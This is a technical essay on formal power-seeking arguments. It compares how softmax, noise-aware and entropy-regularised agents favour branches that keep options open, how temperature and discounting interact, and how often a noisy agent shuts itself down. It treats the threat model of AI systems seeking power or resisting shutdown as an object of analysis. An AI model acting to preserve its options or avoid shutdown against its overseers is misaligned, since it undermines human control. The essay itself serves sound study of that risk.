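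From this they speculate that better training methods are more retargetable and will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. The argument from the game to that forecast is informal, and there is a separate dispute about how far, if at all, counts over reward functions bear on trained systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, expects many of his objections to the original theorem to apply to its extensions as well. One is that arguments for catastrophe need a claim about how much power agents will pursue and how much they will harm others in doing so, which a count of which branch is more likely does not provide.

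### Vote share and average chance

The vote records only which branch is more likely in each version of the utilities, so a branch with a 51% chance gets the same vote as one with a 99% chance. The average chance, which is the probability of going right averaged over all the versions, reflects the margin. The two figures are equal for optimal agents without ties, because every probability is 0 or 1, but they differ at higher temperatures.

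The following table gives the figures for the four softmax agents in the undiscounted fork with utilities 10, 5 and 0. Softmax over outcomes and the entropy-regularised agent share a column because they behave identically here.

| Temperature | Softmax over outcomes; entropy-regularised agent | Softmax over optimal values | Noise-aware softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vote 2/3, average 0.667 | vote 2/3, average 0.667 | vote 2/3, average 0.667 |
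| 5 | vote 2/3, average 0.667 | vote 2/3, average 0.627 | vote 2/3, average 0.584 |
| 10 | vote 2/3, average 0.667 | vote 2/3, average 0.577 | vote 2/3, average 0.528 |
| 20 | vote 1, average 0.667 | vote 2/3, average 0.541 | vote 2/3, average 0.508 |

Under softmax over outcomes, the average chance of going right is 2/3 at every temperature. Across the orbit, each of the three final states has each utility equally often, so each has an average probability of 1/3, and two of them are on the right. The same reasoning applies to the utility minimiser, the satisficer and the agent that chooses at random. For any rule that chooses by utility alone among outcomes that are certain, the average chance equals the larger set's share of the outcomes, so it is not evidence of skill or purpose.

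Temperature changes the probabilities in the individual versions that produce this average. At τ = 1, the agent almost certainly goes right in four versions and almost certainly goes left in the other two. At τ = 20, it goes right with a probability of 58%, 67% or 75% when the left outcome is worth 10, 5 or 0, respectively. It favours right in all six versions, which is why the vote share has risen to 1.

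The jump happens at a temperature of about 10.4. Left has its best chance when its outcome is worth 10, and even then it is the likelier branch only if exp(10/τ) exceeds exp(5/τ) + 1. Writing y for exp(5/τ), the two sides are equal when y² = y + 1, which gives y ≈ 1.618 and τ = 5/ln 1.618 ≈ 10.4. Above this temperature, the outcomes worth 5 and 0 on the right are together more likely than the outcome worth 10 on the left, so no rearrangement of these three utilities makes the agent favour the closed branch.

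This threshold falls slowly as the number of options grows. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 and all the others are worth 0. With N final states on the right and one on the left, the agent is more likely to go right at any temperature above 10/ln N, whichever outcome is worth 10. That temperature is 14.4 for two final states on the right, 4.3 for ten and 2.2 for 99.

The unanimous vote reflects the weaker influence of the agent's goals on its behaviour, rather than a stronger tendency to seek power. At low temperature, someone who wants the agent to accept shutdown can make shutdown the likelier result by giving it the highest utility. Above the threshold, this works only if the differences in utility grow as well. The agent keeps its options open because it chooses an outcome nearly at random, and most outcomes are reached by keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning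 a steering wheel at random from driving to a random destination. At high temperature, an agent that applies softmax over outcomes does the second, so it still needs the competence to reach the outcome it chooses.

### Softmax over optimal values keeps the vote and loses the margin

An agent that applies softmax to each action in turn comes closer to choosing actions at random. Under softmax over optimal values, the probability of reaching each final state depends on where the choices lie as well as on the utilities, as in the earlier example of three equal routes. Swapping the utilities of two final states therefore does not swap their probabilities, so Theorem A.13 does not apply.

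Lemma B.9 in the same paper extends the result from probabilities to any number attached to a set of outcomes, provided that neither relabelling the outcomes and their utilities together nor adding outcomes to the set lowers the number. Under these conditions, if B contains n copies of A, then B has the higher number for at least n times as many utility functions as A does.

The optimal value of a branch is the highest utility in it. This meets both conditions, because relabelling does not change the maximum and adding utilities to the list cannot lower it. With one action for each branch, softmax over optimal values is more likely to go right exactly when right has the higher optimal value, so it favours the same branch as the optimal agent at every temperature.

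The average chance does fall. Write σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) for the logistic function, which converts a difference in value, divided by τ, into a probability. With 10 on the left, the best outcome on the right is worth 5, so the agent goes right with probability σ(−5/τ). With 5 on the left the probability is σ(5/τ), and with 0 on the left it is σ(10/τ). The terms for 10 and 5 add up to 1 at any temperature, which leaves an average of

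$$\frac{1 + \sigma(10/\tau)}{3}.$$

This average falls from 2/3 near τ = 0 towards 1/2 at very high temperatures. It does not depend on the middle utility, so any three utilities with the same range would give the same average.

The loss is greater when the open branch is larger. Suppose there is one final state on the left and 99 on the right, and one of the hundred is worth 10 while the rest are worth nothing. Averaged over which state has the reward, softmax over outcomes goes right 99% of the time at any temperature. Softmax over optimal values at τ = 10 goes right only 73% of the time, because it treats the 99 final states as a single action valued by the best of them. At very high temperatures this figure falls toward 50%, although the agent still favors right for 99 of the 100 possible positions of the reward.

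The tendency holds only because each branch has one action leading into it. Turner and Tadepalli consider a case in Montezuma's Revenge in which the player has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down the ladder. A rule that is retargetable over moves tends to pick one of the other four and die, while a rule that is retargetable over final outcomes tends to survive. Softmax over optimal values lies in between, and whether it tends to survive depends on the temperature τ. If death is worth 0 and the best later outcome is worth 10, the agent survives the first move with probability exp(10/τ)/(exp(10/τ) + 4). That is 65% at τ = 5 and 40% at τ = 10, and it drops below 50% when τ exceeds 10/ln 4, or about 7.2. Above that temperature, the safe move is still more likely than any single deadly one, but less likely than the four deadly moves combined.

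Repeated decisions have a similar effect. If an agent has to choose between safety and death three times in a row, with the same reward of 10 at the end, it picks the safe action with probability 0.731 each time at τ = 10, so it survives all three choices only 39% of the time. An agent can therefore show the tendency in each decision and still be more likely to die than to survive.

### The soft value never falls when outcomes are added

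The entropy-regularised agent compares branches by their soft value, which counts the entropy bonus as well as the utility. For a junction where each action leads to a different final state, and without discounting, the soft value is

$$V_{\text{soft}} = \tau \log \sum_i \exp(u_i/\tau),$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of the i-th final state. For outcomes worth 10 and 0 at τ = 10, it gives the 13.13 found earlier.

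Turner and Tadepalli do not list this agent among their seven rules, but lemma B.9 covers it. The sum depends only on which utilities are in the set, so relabelling leaves it unchanged. Each additional outcome adds a positive term, so the value can only rise. The n-to-1 guarantee therefore holds for the soft value at every temperature.

Adding even a terrible final state, worth −50, to the junction raises its soft value from 13.13 to 13.15. The agent will almost never choose that state, and the small bonus for occasionally choosing it slightly exceeds the expected harm. In the fork, this agent's votes and average chances match those of softmax over outcomes, including the jump to a unanimous vote at 10.4.

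The argument assumes that each action leads to a distinct outcome. Extra actions that all lead to the diamond, such as choosing different seats on the direct train, would raise the left branch's soft value. Relabelling outcomes would not move those extra actions to the right branch, so the lemma would no longer apply.

### Noise-aware softmax can turn against the open branch

A noise-aware agent values a junction at the average utility it expects to get there, given its own mistakes:

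$$V = \frac{\sum_i u_i \exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(u_i/\tau)}.$$

Relabelling does not affect this formula either. But an extra outcome can lower its value, as the useless third option on the right did earlier, and this violates the second condition of lemma B.9. Without that condition, the swap argument fails at the step from "the heart is attractive" to "the box with the heart in it is attractive", because that box also contains the spade, which can lower the box's value.

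The utilities 10, 5 and 0 do not reveal this, because the vote for right stays at 2/3 at every temperature. Raising the middle utility relative to the others is enough. With 6, 5 and 0, the comparison looks like this, each row standing for two of the six permutations:

| Left outcome | Right outcomes | Value of right at τ = 1 | Value of right at τ = 5 | Favoured at τ = 1 | Favoured at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
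| 6 | 5 and 0 | 4.97 | 3.66 | left | left |
| 5 | 6 and 0 | 5.99 | 4.61 | right | left |
| 0 | 6 and 5 | 5.73 | 5.55 | right | right |

In the middle row, an optimal agent would go right for the 6, but a noisy one at τ = 5 picks the 0 at the junction almost a quarter of the time, so a certain 5 is worth more to it. The preference switches when 6σ(6/τ) = 5, which gives τ = 6/ln 5, or about 3.73. Below that temperature, the agent prefers the open branch in two of the three rows, and above it in only one.

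For any three utilities, with h the highest, m the middle one and l the lowest, the vote reverses if m is closer to h than to l. The temperature at which it does so is

$$\tau = \frac{h-l}{\ln\big((m-l)/(h-m)\big)}.$$

When m is closer to l, or exactly halfway as in the Pac-Man utilities, the utility functions in the orbit favor the open branch by two to one at every temperature. "Most utility functions" requires the inequality to hold in every orbit, so orbits like that of 6, 5 and 0 rule out a general theorem for noise-aware agents at a fixed temperature.

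For 6, 5 and 0, the average probability of going right falls from 0.662 at τ = 1 to 0.539 at τ = 5 and 0.512 at τ = 10. It stays above one half even when two thirds of the versions favour left. At τ = 5, this is because left has only a slight advantage in the middle row, while right has a large one in the bottom row.

With more outcomes, the result depends heavily on whether the utilities contain a rare prize or a rare disaster. Take 100 final states again, one on the left and 99 on the right, at τ = 10. If one state is worth 10 and the rest 0, the agent favors right in 99 of the 100 possible assignments, because the prize is usually on the right and the agent has some chance of picking it. If one state is worth 0 and the rest 10, the agent favors left in 99 of the 100, because the disaster is usually on the right and the agent might pick it. In those 99 assignments, however, the right branch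 is worth 9.96 against a certain 10 on the left, so the agent goes left with a probability of only 50.1%. When the disaster is on the left, the agent goes right with a probability of 73%. Averaged over the orbit, it still goes right slightly more than half the time.

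## How an entropy bonus values future choices

The entropy-regularised agent still tends towards the open branch because each distinct outcome added to a junction raises the junction's soft value. Soft value is a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a formula that follows from maximising expected value plus τ times entropy, first at one decision and then at the decision before it. The formula expresses the value of options in units of reward. It also describes an agent that has no entropy bonus but receives random extra rewards, and this second interpretation allows a comparison with POWER.

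### From one decision to the one before

Suppose an agent has n actions with values $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$, where each value covers everything that follows the action, including later bonuses. The agent picks probabilities $p_i$ to maximise

$$\sum_i p_i Q_i - \tau \sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Write Z for the sum of all the $\exp(Q_i/\tau)$, and $q_i = \exp(Q_i/\tau)/Z$ for the softmax probabilities. Then $Q_i = \tau \log Z + \tau \log q_i$, and substituting this into the objective gives

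$$\tau \log Z - \tau \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and is zero only when p equals q. The agent therefore does best by following the softmax probabilities, and the decision is then worth τ log Z. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) takes the same step, maximising a linear function plus entropy, and contrasts the result with an ordinary optimal agent, whose choice does not vary smoothly when rewards change. The soft value varies smoothly, and raising one action's value by a small amount raises the soft value by that amount times the action's probability.

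Under the best policy, $Q_i - \tau \log p_i$ is the same for every action. At the junction of the fork, with B worth 10, C worth 0 and τ = 10, the agent picks B 73.1% of the time. B's utility of 10 plus its bonus of 3.13 equals C's utility of 0 plus its bonus of 13.13. The less likely action has a larger bonus, and the difference in bonuses offsets the difference in utility.

An earlier decision can now use τ log Z as the value of arriving at this one. This gives the soft Bellman equation:

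$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where s′ is the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal agent has a maximum over actions in place of the log-sum. In the undiscounted fork at τ = 10, the junction is worth 13.13 and left is worth 5, so the start is worth 10 log(3.718 + 1.649) = 16.80. Applying the log-sum to the three final states in one go gives the same number, because the exponential of the junction's value divided by τ is just the sum of the weights of B and C.

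In an environment with loops, the values appear on both sides of the equation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, explain why the equation still has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The right-hand side is then a contraction, meaning that applying it to two guesses shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Repeating the update from any starting guess therefore converges to the solution.

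### The price of an option

When a junction leads to n distinct outcomes that are all worth u, its soft value is

$$\tau \log\big(n \exp(u/\tau)\big) = u + \tau \log n.$$

The choice is worth τ log n more than any of the outcomes it offers. The difference is 0 for one outcome, 0.69τ for two, 1.10τ for three and 4.61τ for 100. Each doubling adds 0.69τ, whether from one outcome to two or from 100 to 200. At τ = 10, the agent values a choice among 100 final states worth 0 each as much as a single final state worth 46.

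Massiani and colleagues use a related bound to explain how agents with an entropy bonus behave near danger. If a policy never takes an unsafe action, its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions there. The agent therefore gets a smaller bonus in states with few safe actions and goes towards them less often. But it does not rule out the actions that lead there, because that would reduce its entropy at the current decision. The agent makes the same compromise in the fork at very high temperature, where it goes right two thirds of the time rather than always.

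A new outcome also raises the soft value when outcomes differ in utility. If the agent would choose the new outcome with probability p once it became available, the increase is −τ log(1 − p), or roughly τp when p is small. This explains the earlier result that a final state worth −50 makes the junction slightly more valuable at τ = 10. The agent would choose that state 0.18% of the time, which lowers its expected utility by 0.104 but raises its entropy bonus by 0.122. The net change is positive for any finite utility, because the bonus for choosing an outcome, −τ log p, grows without limit as p shrinks, so a small enough probability always produces a net gain. An agent with this objective therefore never gains by losing access to a distinct outcome, however bad it is.

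A different choice of zero point removes this property. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, subtract from the reward τ times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a fixed reference policy. The soft value then becomes the log of an average instead of the log of a sum:

$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \rho(a \mid s) \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

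where ρ is the reference policy. If ρ is uniform, a choice among n outcomes worth u is worth exactly u, and a poor extra outcome lowers the value by pulling down the average.

Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on KL divergence from a uniform policy doesn't change the agent's behaviour when every state has the same number of actions, n. The divergence is log n minus the entropy, so the two objectives differ by the same constant at every step. In the fork, however, the junction has two actions and A offers no choice. With a uniform reference, the junction's value at τ = 10 falls from 13.13 to 6.20, and the agent goes right 53% of the time instead of 69%. If the reference policy goes right two thirds of the time, the agent goes right 69% of the time again. Its preference for the larger set of outcomes then comes from the reference policy, which already visits that set more often.

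### The same value from random rewards

The log-sum can also be derived from an agent that always takes the best action. Before each decision, every action's value receives an independent random addition. The agent sees these additions and takes the action with the highest total. The additions come from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, shifted to have a mean of zero. This distribution has a single peak and a longer tail on the high side, and its standard deviation is about 12.8 when τ = 10. To someone who cannot see the additions, the agent appears to choose at random, with softmax probabilities. The expected highest total is the soft value, τ log Σ exp($Q_i$/τ).

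*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) contains a short proof. At scale 1, a Gumbel variable centred on location ν falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − ν))). The highest of several independent variables falls below x only if all of them do, so we multiply their probabilities:

$$\prod_i \exp\big(-e^{-(x-\nu_i)}\big) = \exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_i e^{\nu_i}\Big).$$

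The result is another Gumbel distribution, with location log Σ exp($\nu_i$). The mean of a Gumbel variable at scale 1 exceeds its location by about 0.577, and the shift to a mean of zero removes this constant.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives another identity, which connects the random additions to the entropy bonus. The action with the highest total has the same expected total whichever action it is. At the junction, that expected total is 13.13, so the random addition to the chosen action averages 13.13 when the agent takes C, which is worth 0, and 3.13 when it takes B, which is worth 10. The average of these two figures, weighted by how often the agent makes each choice, is 5.82, which equals τ times the entropy of the choice. The entropy-regularised agent therefore behaves like an optimal agent that faces fresh random rewards at every decision. A junction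 is valuable to such an agent because one of its options may turn out to be unusually attractive when the agent gets there.

Economists had this second model, which they call dynamic discrete choice, decades before entropy bonuses became common in reinforcement learning. A standard reference is John Rust's 1987 paper on when a maintenance manager replaces bus engines. Rawat and Rust explain that, in theory, an optimal decision-maker does the same thing whenever the same circumstances recur, but in real records people act differently in circumstances that look identical. Rust accounted for this by assuming that the decision-maker sees more than the economist does. He added Gumbel terms for the part of each action's reward that the economist can't see, which extended Daniel McFadden's earlier model of single choices to sequences of choices. In this reading, the entropy term is the average of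 the rewards that only the decision-maker can see.

Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' interpretation for people, and find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention a third interpretation, from Matějka and McKay (2015), in which softmax choices come from a cost of gathering information about the options. That model covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

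Mai and Jaillet (2020) show in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* that, over an infinite horizon, decision processes with an entropy bonus are equivalent to those with independent Gumbel noise. Two models are equivalent in their sense if, after a fixed adjustment to the rewards, both give the same values and the same optimal policy for every reward function. The equivalence holds because both models lead to the same softmax policy and soft Bellman equation. Mai and Jaillet credit the finite-horizon result to Ermon and colleagues (2015).

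The match is specific to this bonus and this noise. Mai and Jaillet also consider models with other bonuses for randomness, and show that when there are three or more actions, some of these bonuses do not correspond to any single noise distribution. To cover them, they let the distribution vary within a set and use the one most favourable to the agent. For example, suppose each action's noise has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and nothing else about it is fixed. The corresponding bonus is

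$$\sigma \sum_a \sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)}.$$

For n equally good outcomes, this is σ√(n − 1), which grows much faster than a logarithm and reaches 9.95σ for 100 outcomes. All of these agents value options, but how quickly extra options add value depends on the bonus.

### Preference for flexibility

Economists have also approached the subject from the other side, starting with how someone ranks sets of options and asking what could explain the ranking. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. A traveller who pays extra for a ticket valid on either of two trains is choosing the larger menu. Kreps imposes two main conditions on the person's ranking of menus:

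- A menu is never worse than a smaller menu that it contains.
- If adding certain items to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one brings no gain either.

If a person's ranking of menus drawn from a finite list of items meets these conditions, they rank menus as if they had several possible future tastes, scored each menu by its best item under each taste, and added up the scores. The traveller, for example, acts as if unsure which train will suit when the day comes. The theorem does not show that the uncertainty is real, and many different collections of tastes can fit the same ranking.

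The soft value of a junction meets both conditions when its outcomes are distinct. Adding an outcome always raises the value, so the second condition never applies. The Gumbel additions act as the uncertain future tastes. Noise-aware softmax breaks the first condition because an extra final state can lower the value it puts on a junction. The version with a uniform reference policy also breaks it. An ordinary optimal agent meets both conditions with a single taste, so it gains nothing from an outcome it knows it will not pick.

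### Fresh rewards and fixed rewards

POWER has the same form as Kreps's scores, with reward functions in place of tastes. For a state that leads directly to n final states, POWER is the expected maximum of n random rewards, and the soft value of n equally good outcomes is likewise the expected maximum of n random totals. However, Turner and colleagues draw one reward function, which stays fixed while the agent acts, whereas the Gumbel model draws new random additions at every decision.

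| Final states | POWER, uniform rewards | Entropy term, in units of τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.61 |

The POWER column can never exceed 1, while the entropy column has no upper limit. Going from 99 final states to 100 adds 0.0001 to POWER and 0.01τ to the soft value.

This contrast comes from the shape of the two distributions, not from whether rewards are drawn once or repeatedly. As the number of options grows, the expected value of the best uniform reward approaches its upper limit of 1, while that of the best Gumbel variable keeps rising because the distribution has no maximum. If the random additions were uniform between 0 and 1, a choice among n equally good outcomes would be worth u + n/(n + 1), and an agent that received fresh rewards at every decision would also see diminishing returns. If the fixed rewards were Gumbel,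 the formula for POWER would give τ log n. Turner and colleagues exclude that case by requiring rewards to lie within a bounded range. They also prove that no state's POWER exceeds the expected value of the highest reward in the environment.

The entropy column is in units of τ, which is large or small only relative to differences in reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets τ to 1 because the scales of τ and reward cannot be inferred separately from behaviour.

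The timing of the reward draws matters once an agent makes several decisions. Suppose a junction leads to two final states, all rewards are zero and there is no discounting. The junction's soft value is τ log 2. Now let the agent wait once, by moving to a second junction that leads to the same two final states. The first junction then offers two final states and a further choice worth τ log 2, so its soft value doubles to τ log 4. The agent gains because waiting brings a new set of random rewards. If the rewards are fixed, the best of the two final states is the same for a far-sighted agent with or without the option to wait, so POWER stays at 2/3.

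Real preferences probably lie between these extremes, since a person's reasons for liking an option may last for days or years. Rust's model assumes that the unseen rewards are independent from one period to the next, given the circumstances the economist can observe. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say it is made for computational convenience. If the unseen rewards persisted, a second chance to choose would be worth less, and the model would be more like POWER, in which rewards are fixed.

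POWER is an average over many possible agents, each of which knows its own reward function, whereas an entropy bonus is part of a single agent's objective. An optimal agent whose highest reward is at A goes left in the undiscounted fork, whatever the POWER of the junction. An entropy-regularised agent values the options at the junction whatever its reward function is. If A is worth 10, B is worth 5, C is worth 0 and τ = 10, it values the junction at 9.74 and goes right 49% of the time.

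When the final states are distinct, equally good and one step away, soft value and POWER under independent uniform rewards both rank junctions by their number of final states. Even a small change to this setting can make the rankings differ. Suppose one junction leads to two final states worth 10 each, and another leads to three worth 0 each. The second has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, because POWER ignores this particular agent's utilities. At τ = 10, the agent values the first at 16.93 and the second at 10.99. It prefers the second only when τ exceeds 10/log(3/2), or about 24.7. In this example, an entropy bonus therefore makes the agent seek POWER only if the bonus is large enough to outweigh the difference in utility.

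Behaviour in a single environment also does not show that an agent values options. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always explain softmax behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to τ times the logarithm of its probability, where τ is the temperature. Every state, including the junction, then has a soft value of zero, and the agent goes right just as often as before. Under this explanation, it goes right because the move itself has a higher reward. The two explanations can lead to different predictions if the same actions are made to lead to different places. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines its rewards up to a constant. To test whether an agent goes right for the sake of its options, an experimenter would therefore have to change where the actions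 lead and observe its choices again.

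## How temperature and discounting combine

Softmax choice probabilities depend on differences in value divided by the temperature τ. The discount factor γ affects the size of those differences, so raising γ often has a similar effect to lowering τ. The size of this effect depends on how long the consequences of a choice last. For an agent with an entropy bonus, raising γ also increases the value of having choices later, and at a high temperature the agent may choose the branch that leaves more options open almost every time instead of choosing at random.

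### One-off and lasting rewards

Suppose two actions lead to rewards that differ by Δ, starting k steps from now, and the actions differ in nothing else. If the difference lasts for one step, their optimal values differ by Δγ^k. If it lasts for ever, they differ by Δ(γ^k + γ^(k+1) + …), which is Δγ^k/(1 − γ). Under softmax over optimal values, the log-odds of the better action (the natural logarithm of its odds) are therefore

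$$\frac{\Delta\,\gamma^k}{\tau}\ \text{ for a one-off difference, and }\ \frac{\Delta\,\gamma^k}{(1-\gamma)\,\tau}\ \text{ for a lasting one.}$$

With a difference of 1 that starts one step ahead, and a temperature of 5, the agent picks the better action with these probabilities:

| γ | One-off difference | Lasting difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.858 |
| 0.99 | 0.549 | 1.000 |

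Patience barely affects the choice when the actions' rewards differ only once, because a reward one step away never counts for more than its full amount. But when the difference continues at every later step, an agent with γ = 0.99 adds up so many of those steps that it picks the worse action about once in 400 million choices.

The agent chooses between lasting rewards that start after k steps as it would between immediate one-off rewards with the same difference Δ, at an effective temperature of τ(1 − γ)/γ^k. For τ = 5 and a delay of one step, the effective temperature is 5 at γ = 0.5, 0.56 at γ = 0.9 and 0.05 at γ = 0.99. With a delay of ten steps, it is 2,560, 1.43 and 0.055 respectively. A short-sighted agent therefore chooses almost at random between distant rewards unless they differ greatly. Massiani and colleagues note that large delayed rewards can overcome a small γ. At γ = 0.5,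 a reward ten steps away has to be 1,024 times as large as an immediate one to count equally.

The same arithmetic determines how long a noisy agent stays switched on. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step while it runs, and at each step it can either continue or shut itself down permanently and earn nothing more. At τ = 5, its chance of shutting down at each step is 45% for γ = 0.5, so it makes an average of 2.2 choices before it stops. For γ = 0.9, the chance is 14% and the average is 7 choices. For γ = 0.99, the average is about 400 million. The optimal agent never shuts down at any of these discount factors, so γ affects only the noisy agent's behaviour here.

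This amplification depends on applying softmax to unnormalised values. POWER multiplies value by (1 − γ)/γ, and an agent that applied softmax to these rescaled values would pick the better of two lasting rewards, one step away, 55% of the time at every γ. The effect of one-off differences would instead shrink as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 the agent would pick the better one-off reward only 50.05% of the time. Rescaling the values has the same effect as multiplying τ by γ/(1 − γ), so agents with different discount factors compared at one fixed temperature also differ in how noisy their choices are.

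### Patience and the open branch

In the fork, where final states pay their reward at every step, the log-odds of going right under softmax over optimal values are

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,\tau}\Big[(1-\gamma)R(J)+\gamma\max\big(R(B),R(C)\big)-R(A)\Big].$$

The optimal agent compares the branches using the expression in brackets. The sign of that expression determines which branch the agent favours, and the factor in front determines how strongly. Vote shares therefore depend only on γ and equal the optimal agent's, even in the orbit where left won at γ = 1/2.

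The average chance of going right depends on both the temperature τ and the discount factor γ. In the repaired fork, a corridor on the left makes both routes equally long. The three final states give rewards of 10, 5 and 0 per step, the other states give no reward, and the average is over all six orders of the rewards. At τ = 100, the average chance of going right is 0.504 for γ = 0.5, 0.564 for γ = 0.9 and 0.667 for γ = 0.99. At this temperature, the agent chooses almost at random when γ = 0.5 but goes right about as often as an optimal agent when γ = 0.99.

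Noise-aware softmax was the only rule that could favour the closed branch in most orders. With one-off utilities of 6, 5 and 0, it did so at temperatures above 3.73. If the final states give these utilities at every step, the threshold becomes 3.73γ/(1 − γ), which is 3.73 at γ = 0.5 and 33.6 at γ = 0.9. An agent with a temperature of 10 therefore favours the closed branch in most orders when γ is below about 0.73 and the open branch in most orders when γ is above it. Raising γ increases the stakes of the agent's only noisy choice, at the junction, which makes a mistake less likely.

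That result fails when the agent has to keep choosing. Suppose left leads to a dead end that pays 0.6 per step. Right leads into a pair of rooms, and at each step the agent can stay in its room or walk to the other one. One room pays 1 per step and the other pays nothing, and the agent arrives in the worthless one. At τ = 5, the chance of going right is as follows:

| γ | Softmax over optimal values | Noise-aware softmax | Entropy-regularised agent |
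|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.483 | 0.651 |
| 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.451 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.248 | 1.000 |

Under softmax over optimal values, the rooms are worth nearly 1 per step, because an optimal agent would settle in the good one. The noise-aware agent expects to be in the good room only about 55% of the time, so it values the rooms at roughly 0.55 per step, compared with 0.6 for the alternative. This small difference adds up over future steps, and at γ = 0.999 the agent goes right only 0.004% of the time. The entropy-regularised agent wanders between the rooms just as much, but it receives a bonus for doing so, which makes the rooms worth almost 4 per step. A very patient agent can therefore be nearly certain to keep its options open or nearly certain to give them up, depending on the softmax rule.

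### Choices that the agent can undo

The noise-aware agent stays at 55% in the rooms, however patient it is, because a wrong move there costs it only one step's reward. This holds more widely. Suppose two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie in a range of width w. From the worse state, the agent can always move straight to the better one, so

$$V^*(\text{worse}) \ge R(\text{worse}) + \gamma V^*(\text{better}).$$

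Rearranging this shows that the better state's advantage is at most (1 − γ)V*(better) − R(worse). Since (1 − γ)V* can't exceed the highest reward and R(worse) can't be below the lowest, the advantage is at most w, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Turner proves a version of this bound for the average difference over a distribution of reward functions. That work studies a penalty for side effects, which should be very small for movement that is easily reversed.

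For a softmax agent choosing between two such states, the log-odds are then at most γw/τ. With w = 1 and τ = 5, the agent picks the better state at most 55% of the time, even if γ is 0.999. There is no such limit if one of the options is irreversible. A patient agent can therefore move almost at random among connected rooms and still almost never walk through a door that locks behind it. This matches the earlier result that a far-sighted agent's POWER changes mostly through irreversible moves.

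### Changing the discount factor without changing the values

Raising γ usually does two things. It gives future value more weight in the current choice, and it changes the future values themselves. Proposition E.30 in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* offers a way to separate them. Given a reward function R and a discount factor γ, Turner and colleagues construct a second reward function R′ that gives every state the same optimal value at a different discount factor γ′:

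$$R'(s) = V^*_R(s,\gamma) - \gamma' \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s',\gamma)\big].$$

The new reward R′ is the old value minus the best next value discounted at the new rate γ′. The old values then satisfy the Bellman equation for R′ and γ′. That equation has only one solution, so the old values are also the optimal values of the new problem, and the same policies are optimal in both problems.

For a softmax agent, the two problems differ slightly. The log-odds between two actions are γ/τ times the difference in expected next value under the original reward function, and γ′/τ times the same difference under R′. Changing γ to γ′ and rewriting the rewards therefore has exactly the same effect as multiplying τ by γ/γ′, so a more patient agent acts less randomly.

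A numerical example shows how small this part of the effect is. In the plain fork at γ = 0.5, let the reward per step be 4 at A, 10 at B and 0 everywhere else. The optimal value is 10 at the junction and 8 at A, so at τ = 1 the log-odds of going right are 0.5 × 2 = 1. To preserve these values at γ = 0.9, we have to change the rewards to 0.8 per step at A, 2 per step at B, −8 at the junction and −4 at the start. The log-odds then rise to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If we instead keep the original rewards and raise γ to 0.9, the value is 90 at the junction and 40 at A, and the log-odds are 0.9 × 50 = 45. So the increase from 1 to 45 is a factor of 1.8 from the greater weight on future value times a factor of 25 from the wider gap in value.

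This conversion applies to softmax over optimal values. An entropy-regularised agent's soft values depend on τ, so changing the temperature would require rewriting the rewards again.

Turner and colleagues instead use the proposition to show that an agent's non-dominated options don't depend on how patient it is. They call a course of action non-dominated if it is strictly optimal for some reward function at some discount factor. Because rewards can be rewritten, a course of action that is strictly optimal for some reward function at one γ strictly between 0 and 1 is also strictly optimal for some reward function at every other γ in that range. But the share of reward functions that favour each option may still change. In the example, exchanging the original rewards of A and B and then rewriting gives charges of 8 at the start and 3.2 at the junction. These differ from the earlier charges,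 so the two rewritten functions belong to different orbits, although the originals belong to the same one. A count of the reward functions that favour each option at one discount factor therefore can't be assumed to hold at another.

### POWER for short-sighted and far-sighted agents

The action that seeks the most POWER can also depend on γ. Suppose a lobby opens onto three rooms that all lead to the same final state. With independent uniform rewards, the lobby's POWER is (1 − γ) × 3/4 + γ × 1/2, because the agent can choose its next state but not its final one. A junction with two final states has POWER 2/3 at every γ. The lobby has more POWER than the junction when γ is below 1/3 and less when γ is above 1/3.

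Turner's thesis proves that at γ = 0, if actions have deterministic outcomes and rewards are independent and identically distributed, the action that seeks the most POWER is the one that leads to the state with the most immediate successors. At γ = 1, where the agent is fully patient, no action has a positive expected effect on its POWER, because everything it could reach after moving is already within reach. Moving can still lose options, so if the agent can stay where it is, staying is at least as good for its POWER as any other action. The thesis also points out that one policy may seek the most POWER possible at one state and the least possible at the next, much as a consumer earns money in order to spend it.

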